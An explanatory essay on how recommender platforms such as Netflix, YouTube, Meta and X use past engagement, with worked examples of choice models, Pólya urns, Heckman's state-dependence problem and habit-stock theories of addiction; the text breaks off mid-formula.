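# Path dependence on recommender platforms: how past engagement shapes choice, and when platforms gain from exploiting it

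## How recommendation platforms use past engagement

A recommender platform is an online service that picks the few items each user sees from a catalogue too large to browse. YouTube, Netflix, Spotify, Amazon, Instagram and TikTok are examples. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, put the catalogues of Apple Music and Spotify at over 100 million tracks. A subscriber who keeps failing to find anything good may cancel, so software that guesses what she would enjoy saves her the search and helps the company keep her.

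Recommendation platforms guess what a user will want to see largely from what the user did before. Someone who watched three cooking videos yesterday will probably see more cooking videos today, which gives them more chances to watch cooking again. Researchers call this path dependence, which roughly means that early choices can have a lasting effect on later ones, even for a person who started with no special liking for what they chose. The company that decides what users see also earns money from what they then do.

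### One round of the loop

A platform shows a user a small set of items at a time, called a menu. It can be a page of film posters or products, or a few posts on a phone screen. The user picks one item or none. The platform records what happened, uses the record to update its prediction of what she will do next, and builds the next menu from that prediction. The record consists of engagement, meaning clicks, watch time, likes, shares, return visits and other behaviour that a server can log.

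Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes one such loop for Facebook's short videos. The system first gathers reels from accounts the user follows, reels similar to those she recently interacted with, and reels from accounts similar to the ones she follows or has interacted with. A lightweight model then narrows these to between 10 and 100. Further models estimate how she would respond to each remaining reel, and the system combines the estimates into a relevance score for each reel and sorts the reels by that score.

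Meta lists ten of the predictions it makes about how a user will respond to a reel, including how long she will watch, whether she will watch to the end, whether she will like it, whether she will continue to another reel, and whether she will hide it or ask for less of its kind. Meta lists the reels she has recently liked, watched, shared or commented on as an input to all ten, including the prediction of whether she will reject a reel.

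Other inputs come from strangers, such as the number of people who watched the reel to completion, so other people's past engagement also affects what a user is shown. Calvano and colleagues point out that an item that becomes popular early, perhaps by chance, can be recommended more often and so become more popular still. In collaborative filtering, a common technique, the platform keeps a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Typically only 1 to 5 percent of the cells hold an observed rating. The software fills in the rest by finding patterns across users, so its predictions for one person depend partly on the past choices of similar people.

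How do ten or more predictions become one ranking? Meta's description stops at the relevance score, but X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, has published the form of the calculation for its For You feed. A model estimates the probability of each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, following the author, muting and blocking. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

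$$\text{final score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a)$$

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a share 2 and a block −20. A post with a 10 percent chance of a like, 2 percent of a share and 0.1 percent of a block scores 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.12. A more provocative post, with chances of 12, 3 and 1 percent, scores 0.12 + 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.02 and ranks lower, although more people would like and share it. If blocks had a weight of −4 instead, the provocative post would rank narrowly higher, with 0.14 against 0.136. A company's priorities therefore enter the ranking through its choice of weights, and everything else comes from the engagement history.

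The loop can turn quickly because a platform need not rebuild its model after every click. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model of viewing on Netflix that shows why. They estimated one set of parameters, common to all two million users in their data, that converts any sequence of watched titles into a current state of preference. When a subscriber watches something new, her sequence gets longer and her state changes, while the parameters stay put. (This is the researchers' model of demand, separate from the software that arranges the Netflix homepage, although five of the six authors worked for Netflix and the sixth was a paid contractor.)

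### How a user picks from a menu

The platform's ranking score is a forecast. What the user actually does depends on her own preferences, and a theory of the loop needs a rule for that as well. A simple and widely used one appears in Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*. Each item $i$ has a preference score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for this user at this moment, and the chance that she picks it from a menu $K$ is its share of the menu's total score:

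$$P(i \mid K) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in K} s_j}$$

Suppose a viewer, Ana, sees a cooking clip with a score of 0.8, a football clip with 0.4 and a news clip with 0.4. The scores total 1.6, so she picks cooking half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the platform replaces the news clip with a comedy clip that scores 0.8, the total rises to 2.0. Ana now picks cooking 40 percent of the time and football 20 percent, although she likes both as much as before.

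In Agarwal and Brown's version, the user always picks something. Real users can close the app, and Zielnicki and colleagues include that option in their model of Netflix. The proportional rule can include it too if "watch nothing" is given its own score. With a score of 0.4 added to Ana's original menu, she would choose to watch nothing 20 percent of the time and cooking 40 percent of the time.

A known weakness of the rule is that it keeps the ratio between any two items' chances of being chosen fixed, whatever else is on the menu. If a second, nearly identical cooking clip, also with a score of 0.8, is added to the original three, the rule gives the two cooking clips a combined 67 percent of choices, up from 50 percent for the first clip alone. A real viewer might instead split her cooking choices between the two clips and watch as much football as before. The rule can therefore exaggerate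 how much a platform gains by adding near-copies to a menu, but it is still useful for studying how menus affect choice when the items are reasonably distinct.

Agarwal and Brown summarise a user's past in a memory vector, which gives each item's share of everything she has chosen. If Ana has made four choices, three of cooking and one of football, her vector is 75 percent cooking and 25 percent football. If her fifth choice is news, it becomes 60 percent cooking, 20 percent football and 20 percent news. A preference model turns the vector into new scores, which govern her next choice. Because the vector is a plain average, a single choice moves it much less as the record grows, from a fifth of the total for the fifth choice to a hundredth for the hundredth.

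On some services, the menu also restricts choice less than the formula suggests. A Netflix subscriber can search for a title that her homepage doesn't show. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore treat a recommendation as a bonus added to a title's appeal, and let the user choose anything else in the catalogue (about 7,000 titles in the United States). They estimate that showing a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it. They also compared how often a title is watched by the users to whom Netflix recommends it and by an average user who does not see it recommended. Exposure alone explained 6.8 percent of the gap. Another 51.3 percent arose because the targeted users were more likely to watch the title anyway, and the remaining 41.9 percent because a recommendation influences those users more than it would others. Counting how often people watch what a platform recommends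 will therefore greatly overstate the effect of recommendations on viewing.

### Four places where history is stored

Suppose Ana, who has never been interested in chess, watches a chess clip tonight and another tomorrow. The platform's log will contain two chess views in a row, which could be connected in at least four ways.

The clip may have changed Ana herself. She may now follow chess a little better and enjoy it more, or she may have begun to form a habit of watching it before bed. Either way, her score for chess in the choice rule would have gone up, say from 0.2 to 0.4. Because this change is in her tastes and habits, she would keep it if she moved to a rival service or went to a chess club.

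She may instead enjoy chess as much as she always did, but have learned from the clip that this presenter exists and that people make lively ten-minute chess videos. The next day she searches for the presenter by name. In this case, her past viewing affects her choice by changing what she knows is available. The bonus in the Netflix model can include this effect, since Zielnicki and colleagues interpret it as a mixture of making people more likely to consider a title and giving them information about its quality. The difference between knowledge and taste matters for judging the platform, because a user who learns that something exists has gained an option, whether or not she uses it.

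Alternatively, Ana may not have changed. The platform logged ten minutes of chess, raised its estimate that she would watch more, and tomorrow shows her a chess clip in place of the news clip. Her menu then has cooking with a score of 0.8, football with 0.4 and chess with 0.2, so she picks chess with a chance of 0.2 / 1.4, or 14 percent. Without tonight's clip the chance would have been zero, because chess would not have been on the menu. In this case, the history is in the platform's model of the user. This effect can combine with a change in taste. If her score for chess has also doubled to 0.4, the chance rises to 25 percent.

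Finally, Ana may have pressed "follow" while the clip was playing. A follow is an instruction that stays in force until she cancels it, even if she never watches chess again. X handles such instructions separately from its predictions about what a user will like. One component collects recent posts from the accounts she follows, another searches the rest of the network for posts that match her engagement history, and the system ranks the two sets together. Follows and predictions are not entirely separate, though, because when X's model ranks posts, it also estimates the probability that a user will follow the author.

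YouTube lets users remove some of the signals behind their recommendations while keeping others. It lists watch history, search history, channel subscriptions, likes, dislikes and "Not interested" clicks as separate signals, and its homepage relies mainly on watch history. A user can turn off and delete her watch history. If she has no significant history left, the homepage shows only a search bar and a side menu, though she can still browse the channels she subscribes to. Deleting the history removes much of YouTube's model of her, but it doesn't change her subscriptions, what she has come to enjoy or what she knows to search for. If a user who often watches chess videos keeps watching them at the same rate afterwards, YouTube's record of her viewing was probably not what kept her watching.

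### What platforms earn money from

A platform's objective is the quantity it sets its system to increase. Agarwal and Brown do not specify this quantity in their model, but mention advertising revenue, watch time and purchases as possibilities. Which one a company cares about depends a good deal on who pays it and for what.

Almost 98 percent of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. Meta (2026) reported $59.4 billion from ads out of $60.8 billion in total revenue for the second quarter of 2026, and MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reported $63.06 billion out of $64.60 billion for the third. An advertising platform sells its users' attention, and more time in the app means more places to put an ad. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said that revenue is driven by engaging experiences and by how effectively the company makes money from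 that engagement. She also reported that a new ranking system for Reels, which draws on a deeper history of each user, raised the number of sessions on Instagram by 0.15 percent. The stored history improved the system's predictions, and better predictions led to more use. Because Instagram has 2 billion daily users, even a small percentage increase adds many sessions.

Netflix charges a monthly subscription, so an extra hour of viewing brings in no extra fee that month, and the company needs subscribers to stay. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, wrote that Netflix tested changes to its algorithms with a focus on retention and medium-term engagement. Viewing still matters because it helps predict who will renew. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that engagement would fall by 12 percent if Netflix replaced its current recommender with one that showed everybody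 the most popular titles, and by 4 percent if it returned to the sort of algorithm it used a decade ago. They use engagement and variety of viewing as proxies for the system's value to the firm because both correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention.

Calvano and colleagues cite retailers such as Amazon and Zalando for tailoring their displays to browsing and purchase histories. These retailers earn money when somebody buys, so even a long, enjoyable browsing session is worth little to them if it doesn't lead to an order or at least a click on a paid listing.

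These objectives can favor different recommendations. Suppose a thriller would keep Ana watching for 30 minutes tonight, while a language lesson would keep her for only 20 but make her one percentage point less likely to leave the service at the end of the month. If ads bring in 2 cents a minute, the thriller earns 60 cents tonight and the lesson earns 40. If Ana instead pays $15 a month, the minutes earn nothing, and the lesson is worth 15 cents in expected fees. A bookshop would recommend a grammar book instead, because it makes money from selling books.

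The answer also depends on how much the company values future rewards. A discount factor, usually written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a reward one step in the future counts today. Suppose the lesson brings Ana back tomorrow for an extra visit worth 30 cents in ads. The lesson is then worth 40 + 30$\gamma$ cents to the advertising platform, which is more than the thriller's 60 cents if $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. A myopic platform, with $\gamma$ at zero, shows the thriller. So whether a company relies on advertising or subscriptions does not by itself determine how patient it is. Many companies also have both kinds of income. Meta, for example, has started to sell a subscription called Meta One.

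None of these sums includes Ana's interests. User welfare is how well off she is, as distinct from what she clicks, and any claim about it has to name a standard. That standard could be her own rating of a video after she has watched it, or whether, on reflection, she would want to spend the evening the same way again. People click on things they regret, and the companies know it. A YouTube guide separates appeal (whether viewers click), engagement (here, only how long they watch) and satisfaction (whether they enjoy it). YouTube measures satisfaction with likes, dislikes and surveys. Meta's engineers, quoted in PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, called engagement signals noisy and conceded that these signals may miss what people care about. They now collect thousands of survey answers a day to train an extra model for Reels. Zielnicki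 and colleagues think that higher retention should reflect greater welfare, but they decline to put a figure on what recommendations are worth to users, because the same extra viewing could have several explanations, with different implications for the viewer.

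## What path dependence is and how to tell it from stable taste

Choices are state dependent when a past choice causally changes the chance of a later one. For example, Ana watched a cooking clip yesterday. If picking football instead would have made her less likely to watch a cooking clip today, her viewing is state dependent. Her viewing is path dependent if the pattern it settles into in the long run depends on early events or their order, with her initial tastes and the available items held fixed.

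State dependence does not have to produce path dependence. Suppose Ana chooses between cooking and football each day and has an 80 percent chance of repeating yesterday's choice. If she starts with cooking, the chance that she picks it is 80 percent a day later, 68 percent after two days and 50.3 percent after ten. If she starts with football, the chance that she picks cooking after ten days is 49.7 percent. Each choice influences the next, but after ten days her first choice makes almost no difference.

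Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, makes the same distinction between history that matters for the next outcome and history that matters in the long run. He relies on the ergodic theorem, under which a process has a single long-run distribution, whatever its past, if it has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. Page uses "state dependence" only for finite processes of this sort, whereas most economists use it in a causal sense. *Heterogeneity and Dynamic Dependence in Panel Analysis of Individual Behavior* (2022) reports an effect that fades in this way in Australian data, where a health shock only temporarily affected whether people worked.

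Effects also tend to fade when recent choices count for more than old ones. This is the case with a habit stock, a running total of past consumption that shrinks over time. If old choices keep their full weight, the effects may fade very slowly or never.

### Three rules for the same two items

Suppose an app always shows Ana the same two items, A and B, and she always picks one. Her chance of picking A is A's share of the total score. She starts with one past choice of each. Everything then depends on how an item's score follows from $v$, its share of her past choices:

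- **Counting rule:** the score is the number of times she has picked the item.
- **Floor rule:** the score is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)v$ with $\lambda = 0.1$, so even an item she never picks keeps a score of at least 0.1.
- **Squared rule:** the score is $v^2$.

Here is her chance of picking A again after an unbroken run of A:

| Picks of A in a row | Counting rule | Floor rule | Squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
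| 1 | 67% | 64% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 86% | 79% | 97% |
| 10 | 92% | 84% | 99% |

Over a few picks, the counting rule and the floor rule look much alike. In the long run they have little in common.

The counting rule is known as Pólya's urn. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the share of red balls always settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If we could rerun Ana's life from the same start, she might end up picking A 15 percent of the time in one run and 80 percent in another.

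Early picks have the most influence. If the app could force Ana's first pick, choosing A instead of B would raise A's expected long-run share from one third to two thirds. Forcing her hundredth pick would shift it by only about one percentage point. The order of past picks, though, does not affect later ones. Three As followed by one B and one B followed by three As each have a probability of 1 in 20, and both leave the urn in the same state. Page therefore does not call Pólya's urn path dependent. He coined "phat dependence" for processes in which past events matter but their order doesn't. The urn is path dependent under the broader definition, which counts early events as well as order.

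Under the floor rule, Ana's chance of picking A is $(0.1 + 0.9v)/1.1$, where $v$ is now A's share of her past picks. If that share is 70 percent, her chance of picking A next is only 66.4 percent, so on average each new pick moves the share back towards one half. But the $t$-th pick can move an average over $t$ picks by only about $1/t$. The expected gap between A's share and one half therefore closes by a fraction of about $0.18/t$ per round, and so shrinks like $t^{-0.18}$. After 100 times as many rounds, about 43 percent of the gap remains.

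Suppose A has a 70 percent share after 100 picks. On average, its share will fall to about 59 percent after 10,000 picks and 54 percent after a million. At 50 clips a day, 10,000 picks take over six months and a million take 55 years, so the early picks still matter over a normal lifespan. On the strict definition, however, there is no path dependence, because the long-run share is one half whatever happens early on.

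Pemantle discusses the same process under the name Friedman's urn. Each draw adds balls of both colours, but more of the colour drawn. Each colour's share eventually returns to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. In that case, though, 99 percent of the gap between the share and one half would remain after 100 times as many rounds. The example supports Page's argument that increasing returns, where picking something makes it more likely to be picked again, are not enough for long-run path dependence.

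The squared rule makes one item take over. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, give the general condition. Write $F(k)$ for an item's score when its count is $k$. One item wins all but finitely many picks exactly when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{F(k)} < \infty$$

for at least one item. (Squaring shares or squaring counts gives the same choices, because the common denominator cancels.)

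One way to see why is to give each item its own clock, which rings when the item is picked. When an item's count is $k$, the wait for its next pick is random and averages $1/k^2$ hours. Choosing the item whose clock rings next is equivalent to using the squared rule. The average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 hours, so an item can collect infinitely many picks in a finite time. Once one item has done so, the other's count stays finite. Under the counting rule, the waits average 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so neither item collects infinitely many picks in a finite time.

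The takeover can be fast, with a 54 percent chance that Ana never picks anything except her first choice. In a longer contest, even an item with a small lead of 155 to 145 has roughly an 84 percent chance of taking over, according to a limit theorem that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review.

### Lock-in, filter bubbles, rabbit holes and addiction

Economists found this kind of takeover in markets long before recommender platforms existed. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled two technologies that compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose B's fans value it 10 units more than A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one unit to its value. Once A leads by more than 10 adopters, every later buyer chooses A, including those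 who prefer B. Arthur described such a market as locked in. The winner need not be the better technology, and a small subsidy for the loser may have no effect.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) tells the history of the typewriter keyboard in these terms. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival makers soon sold more sensible layouts. But when touch typing arrived, its teachers built it around QWERTY. Offices wanted the layout that most typists knew, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Makers could change the keys on a machine cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so the makers adopted QWERTY. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching to the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

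In these markets, one person's choice changes the payoff to the next person, whereas in the three rules for Ana, her own choices change her later ones. A platform can have both kinds of feedback, because it ranks items partly by what other users did. In either case, lock-in is path dependence in which a modest push no longer changes the outcome. Ana gets locked in under the squared rule but not under the floor rule.

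A filter bubble is a narrow, personal selection of information that a recommender creates around one user. It need not involve path dependence. A lifelong chess fan who sees only chess may be in a bubble that matches a taste she always had. Path dependence can also occur without a bubble, since Pólya's urn could leave Ana with an even mix of A and B. Even when a user's consumption narrows, recommendations may not be responsible. *The Social Network Mixtape* (Aridor 2022) describes simulations in which each user consumed increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Adding recommendations made each user's consumption more varied but also more like other users' consumption.

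The term rabbit hole refers to movement from mainstream material towards something specialised or extreme. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) defines it as the joint result of personalization and certain video categories that quickly draw recommendations away from the mainstream. This term also doesn't imply a lasting effect, because a user could be out of a rabbit hole a week after entering it.

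A person is addicted when past use increases her desire for more and she finds it hard to stop even when she wants to. Addiction requires state dependence, but so does a harmless habit such as watching the news at breakfast. And if a product addicts nearly everyone who tries it, the outcome hardly depends on early events.

### Heckman's problem

All of this assumes we know how the past affects Ana. A researcher usually has only a record of what people chose, and Pólya's urn shows that such a record may reveal little about how past choices affected later ones.

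A large group of users can match the urn even if their past choices have no effect on them. If each user has a fixed chance $p$ of picking A, and $p$ is spread evenly across the group from 0 to 1, half of all first picks are A. Users who picked A first tend to have a high $p$, so two thirds of them pick A again, as in the urn. The match holds for sequences of any length. Pemantle derives this from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, by which draws from the urn have the same probabilities as draws by someone who first selects a random $p$ and then sticks to it. No record of choices, however long, can tell the two apart. Yet a different first menu could have changed what Ana watches for years if the urn is right, but not if her tastes are fixed.

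Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) gave the general problem its standard form. People who have experienced an event are often more likely to experience it again. This is true state dependence if an otherwise identical person without the experience would behave differently. The dependence is spurious if people differ in lasting ways that the researcher hasn't measured. In Heckman's example of unemployment, a short-term jobs programme has lasting benefits if being out of work makes people less employable, but none if some people are just more prone to unemployment.

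Spurious path dependence can look strong. Suppose half of users pick chess 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, regardless of what they did before. In their pooled records, a user who picked chess last time has an 82 percent chance of picking it again, while one who didn't has an 18 percent chance of picking it. Heckman's remedy is to follow the same people over time and give each one her own baseline. He applied a more general version of this idea to married women's employment and found that past work still had an important effect for women beyond the childbearing years. Methods that handled the differences between women poorly had greatly exaggerated that effect.

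A personal baseline helps because we can use the order of picks to test whether tastes are fixed. If Ana's chance of picking A never changes, the sequences AAB and ABA are equally likely. Under the squared rule, AAB has a probability of 4 percent and ABA 5 percent, so earlier picks must be affecting later ones. Under the floor rule, the probabilities are 9.4 and 9.1 percent, a difference that would take tens of thousands of users to detect. Under the counting rule, they are equal, so the test finds nothing even though every pick affects the next.

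*Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) develops a more elaborate version of this approach. It compares records that are equally informative about a person's lasting tastes, so those tastes drop out of the calculation. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) models choices among several options, such as brands, with separate terms for a person's lasting tastes and the effect of past choices.

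Even if the order of Ana's picks matters, one pick may not have caused another. She may have taken up running in January for reasons unconnected with the app and watched running videos until she lost interest in April, which would also make her picks cluster. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) states that rejecting the assumption that order is irrelevant does not by itself distinguish state dependence from changing tastes or runs of similar random shocks.

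Another problem is that a log omits everything that shaped the user before the log began. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020) studied this in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, using records of household shopping. They found that common shortcuts for handling the missing history can distort the estimated state dependence by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

Ignoring state dependence is also a mistake. Households often keep an old insurance or electricity plan when switching would save them a lot of money. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) warns that an analyst who leaves out the effect of past choices will confuse this persistence with indifference to price.

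Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought before, even after allowing for lasting differences in taste and for temporary changes in taste that carry over between purchases. The working-paper version covers margarine and refrigerated orange juice. The pattern fitted a form of loyalty created by past purchases, but not the effort of searching or learning about quality. It would be rash to apply this last result to video, where viewers meet new titles all the time and have much more to learn than margarine buyers.

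### When the platform's model has changed

A recommender platform changes the next menu in response to a user's choice, while a supermarket shelf stays roughly the same after a customer buys orange juice. This adds a third explanation for repeated choice. Watching one chess clip may change only the platform's model of Ana, which leads it to show her another. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* includes a general form of this possibility, in which past outcomes affect the present by changing a person's circumstances.

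Le Merrer and colleagues isolated the platform's role by using automated scripts, which have no tastes, as viewers. In early 2022 they ran the scripts on YouTube, each starting with a fresh profile. Some scripts watched 20 videos in a row from a popular children's channel, for about five minutes each, while others picked videos at random from the homepage. At first, about 94 percent of the recommended videos were not available on YouTube's children's service. This share fell to 41.5 percent for the scripts that watched children's videos, with most of the drop coming within the first three videos. It hardly changed for the scripts that picked at random. Because the scripts had no tastes that could change, the whole change was in YouTube's model. The experiment could not show how often a person would have clicked on the new recommendations.

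To separate all three explanations, a researcher needs a change in past choices that is unrelated to taste, and control over the later menu. Outside events can provide such a change. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* uses hurricanes, and Aridor used software to block people's access to Instagram or YouTube, then tracked how they spent their time after the block ended. A platform can do better by randomizing its menus.

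Suppose the platform shows a chess clip on Monday to a random half of its users, all of whom resemble Ana, and everyone who sees the clip watches it. On Tuesday it shows everyone the same menu: cooking with a score of 0.8, football with 0.4, and chess. If Monday's clip raised the score for chess from 0.2 to 0.4, 25 percent of those who saw it now pick chess, against 14 percent of the others. Neither lasting differences in taste nor the platform's model can explain the 11-point gap, because the platform chose at random who saw the clip and then showed everyone the same menu.

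Now suppose the platform builds Tuesday's menus as usual and offers chess only to people who watched it on Monday. The gap becomes 25 points, since nobody else can pick chess. The extra 14 points come from the platform's model. Repeating Tuesday's comparison a month later would show whether the other 11 points had faded.

### What the Netflix study measured

Zielnicki and colleagues try to separate what Netflix subscribers like from what Netflix shows them, using a model of 35 days of viewing from early 2025. The model learns numerical characteristics for each title from viewing patterns, and it places the dating show *Love Is Blind* close to other dating shows. It estimates a subscriber's current preferences from a weighted combination of the titles she has watched.

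To separate the effect of recommendations from users' existing tastes, Zielnicki and colleagues compare users who look the same in Netflix's data but see different recommendations. The recommendations differ partly because the software picks some titles at random to collect data. The comparison works only if their model accounts for all the information the software used to choose what to show.

They therefore checked the model against a randomized experiment. For five weeks, Netflix made a category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent for eight groups of about a million randomly chosen users each, and made other titles less prominent to make room. The researchers measured where the lost viewing went. If the demoted titles lost 100 viewings in total and a comedy gained five of them, the comedy's "diversion ratio" would be 5 percent. The model's predicted ratios had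 a correlation of 0.86 with those in the experiment, which is good evidence that the model captures how viewers substitute one title for another.

They then used the model to simulate simpler recommenders. Engagement, measured as the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 16 percent with random recommendations, 12 percent if everyone were shown the most popular titles, and 4 percent with matrix factorization, the decade-old technique. Matrix factorization and popularity-based recommendations would also concentrate viewing on fewer titles, raising a standard index of concentration by 37.5 percent and 42.5 percent respectively. On these figures, Netflix's current system broadens what its audience watches as a whole, but any one subscriber's viewing could still have narrowed.

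Zielnicki and colleagues divide the viewing gap between targeted and average users into three parts: selection (the targeted users' existing liking for a title), exposure, and targeting (their stronger response to a recommendation). With matrix factorization, the three would be roughly equal, so the large role of targeting comes from the current system. Moderately popular titles gain most from targeting, because almost everyone already likes the biggest hits and the most obscure titles may appeal to too few people to target well.

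The model lets tastes change with viewing, but it doesn't isolate the causal effect of past choices. A subscriber who has watched ten crime dramas gets a higher predicted liking for crime, whether those dramas created the taste or merely revealed it. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that they were more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating these two channels. Their randomized check doesn't separate them either, because it tests substitution between titles, not what viewing one title does to later tastes. The 51.3 percent for selection therefore doesn't measure taste untouched by Netflix, since some viewers may like crime dramas because Netflix recommended one to them years ago.

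## How consumption changes later demand

Watching something can make a person want more of it later, make her want less of it, or leave her tastes unchanged and only teach her what to expect. The main theories differ on which of these happens, and the answer helps determine whether a platform's early recommendations have lasting effects.

### A running total of past use

The habit stock is the simplest description of a demand that grows with use. If Ana watches $x(t)$ hours of video in week $t$, her stock at the start of the next week is

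$$S(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,S(t) + x(t)$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the old stock that fades each week. With $\delta = 0.5$, an hour she watched last week counts in full, an hour from the week before counts half, and an hour from the week before that counts a quarter.

Suppose her viewing follows the rule $x = 4 + 0.3S$. She would watch four hours a week with no habit, and each unit of stock adds 0.3 hours. When her viewing is steady, her stock is twice her weekly viewing, because the half that fades must equal what she adds. The rule then becomes $x = 4 + 0.6x$, so she settles at 10 hours a week with a stock of 20.

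One week she travels and watches only 6 hours. Her stock falls to 16, so she watches 8.8 hours the next week, then 9.04, then 9.23, which are 1.2, 0.96 and 0.77 hours below her usual 10. The shortfall shrinks by 20 percent each week after her return, because 50 percent of the gap in her stock carries over and her lower viewing adds another 30 percent of that gap. The shortfalls after the trip add up to 1.2/(1 − 0.8), or 6 hours, so the trip reduces her viewing by 10 hours in total, including the 4 she missed while away.

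Ana's viewing here is state dependent but not path dependent, because it always returns to 10 hours. With a stronger habit, it can become path dependent. Each shortfall is $(1-\delta) + b$ times the last, where $b$ is the effect of a unit of stock on viewing, so shortfalls grow if $b$ is larger than $\delta$. Under the rule $x = -2 + 0.6S$, with viewing at zero whenever the formula gives a negative number, 10 hours a week is still a steady level, but each shortfall is 1.1 times the last. After the same trip, Ana watches 7.6 hours, then 7.36, then 7.10, and by the sixteenth week she has stopped altogether. If she had instead watched 14 hours in that one week, her viewing would have kept climbing until she ran out of time, so a single unusual week can determine her long-run habit.

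### What a consumer who sees it coming does

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) uses unstable levels like this one to explain addiction. In the theory, a person's enjoyment depends on what she consumes now and on her stock of past consumption, and she plans consistently to maximise her utility over time. Strong addiction requires past use to have a big effect on present use. Some steady levels are then unstable, so a small departure can lead to a large rise in use or a rapid fall to abstention. The theory also implies that people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey" and that addicts respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones.

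The theory is based on marginal value, which is what one more hour is worth. If Ana's last hour of viewing is worth $4 + 0.3S - x$ dollars, a bigger stock makes that hour more valuable, and each extra hour is worth less than the one before. If she thinks only about this week, she watches until the last hour is worth nothing, which gives $x = 4 + 0.3S$. This is her first rule, so that rule describes someone who ignores the future.

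If Ana looks ahead, she also considers how watching now will affect her later. For simplicity, assume she plans for only this week and next, cares about both equally, and starts with a stock of 20. An extra hour now adds one unit to next week's stock. If she watches 10 hours next week, each will be worth 30 cents more, a gain of $3. But the habit may also harm her, for example through poor sleep. If each unit of stock does $3 of harm next week, the two effects cancel and she watches 10 hours, as she would without foresight. If it does $5 of harm, she cuts down to 7.8 hours. If it does none, she watches 13.3 hours as an investment, much as someone might listen to a lot of jazz to enjoy it more later. A consumer with foresight therefore consumes less when a habit is harmful overall and more when it is beneficial.

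A price change announced in advance can reveal whether people look ahead. Suppose Ana learns that each hour of viewing will cost her $5 next week. She expects to watch less then, so a strong habit will be worth less to her, and she cuts this week's viewing by about 1.6 hours. A consumer without foresight would not cut back until the charge begins. In data on cigarettes, Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and more educated people.

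Many people want restraints such as an app that locks them out of YouTube. A person who follows a consistent plan has no reason to pay for one, because she would watch only as much as she had planned. To explain why people want these restraints, a model must include both habit and a self-control problem, in which people consume more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance.

### Exposure, surprise and adaptation

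A recommender mostly affects what Ana watches, but the habit stock tracks how much she watches. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into rules for how tastes change. A user has a preference vector $\pi$, a list of numbers for how much she likes each attribute of the content, and an item has a vector $v$ on the same attributes. Her rating of the item is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, plus random noise. In what follows, $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast her tastes change.

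**Mere exposure** is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. After each item, the user's tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards it, whatever she thought of it:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + g\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

If Ana's taste for chess starts at 0, every item is a chess clip with a value of 1, and $g$ is 0.1, her taste rises to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.27, and reaches 0.65 after ten clips. In this formula, taste is a habit stock, and a fraction $g$ of it fades with each item.

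Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw pictures of made-up products. Each extra exposure raised their rating of a product's shape by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Much of the other evidence comes from showing people meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters they can't read. These stimuli are very different from a half-hour documentary, so the findings may not apply to one.

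Mere exposure alone does not produce lasting path dependence. If the sequence of items is fixed in advance, only half a percent of Ana's starting taste remains after 50 items. But her early tastes can have a lasting effect if the platform uses them to choose what comes next. In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew the user to one item and kept her there. When the recommender picked at random, her tastes fluctuated around the middle of the range.

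**Operant conditioning** means that people do more of what has rewarded them. In this version, the reward is a pleasant surprise. Let $z_t$ be the arctangent of the gap between the user's rating of an item and the rating she has come to expect, which is an average of her past ratings with more weight on recent ones. Her tastes then change by

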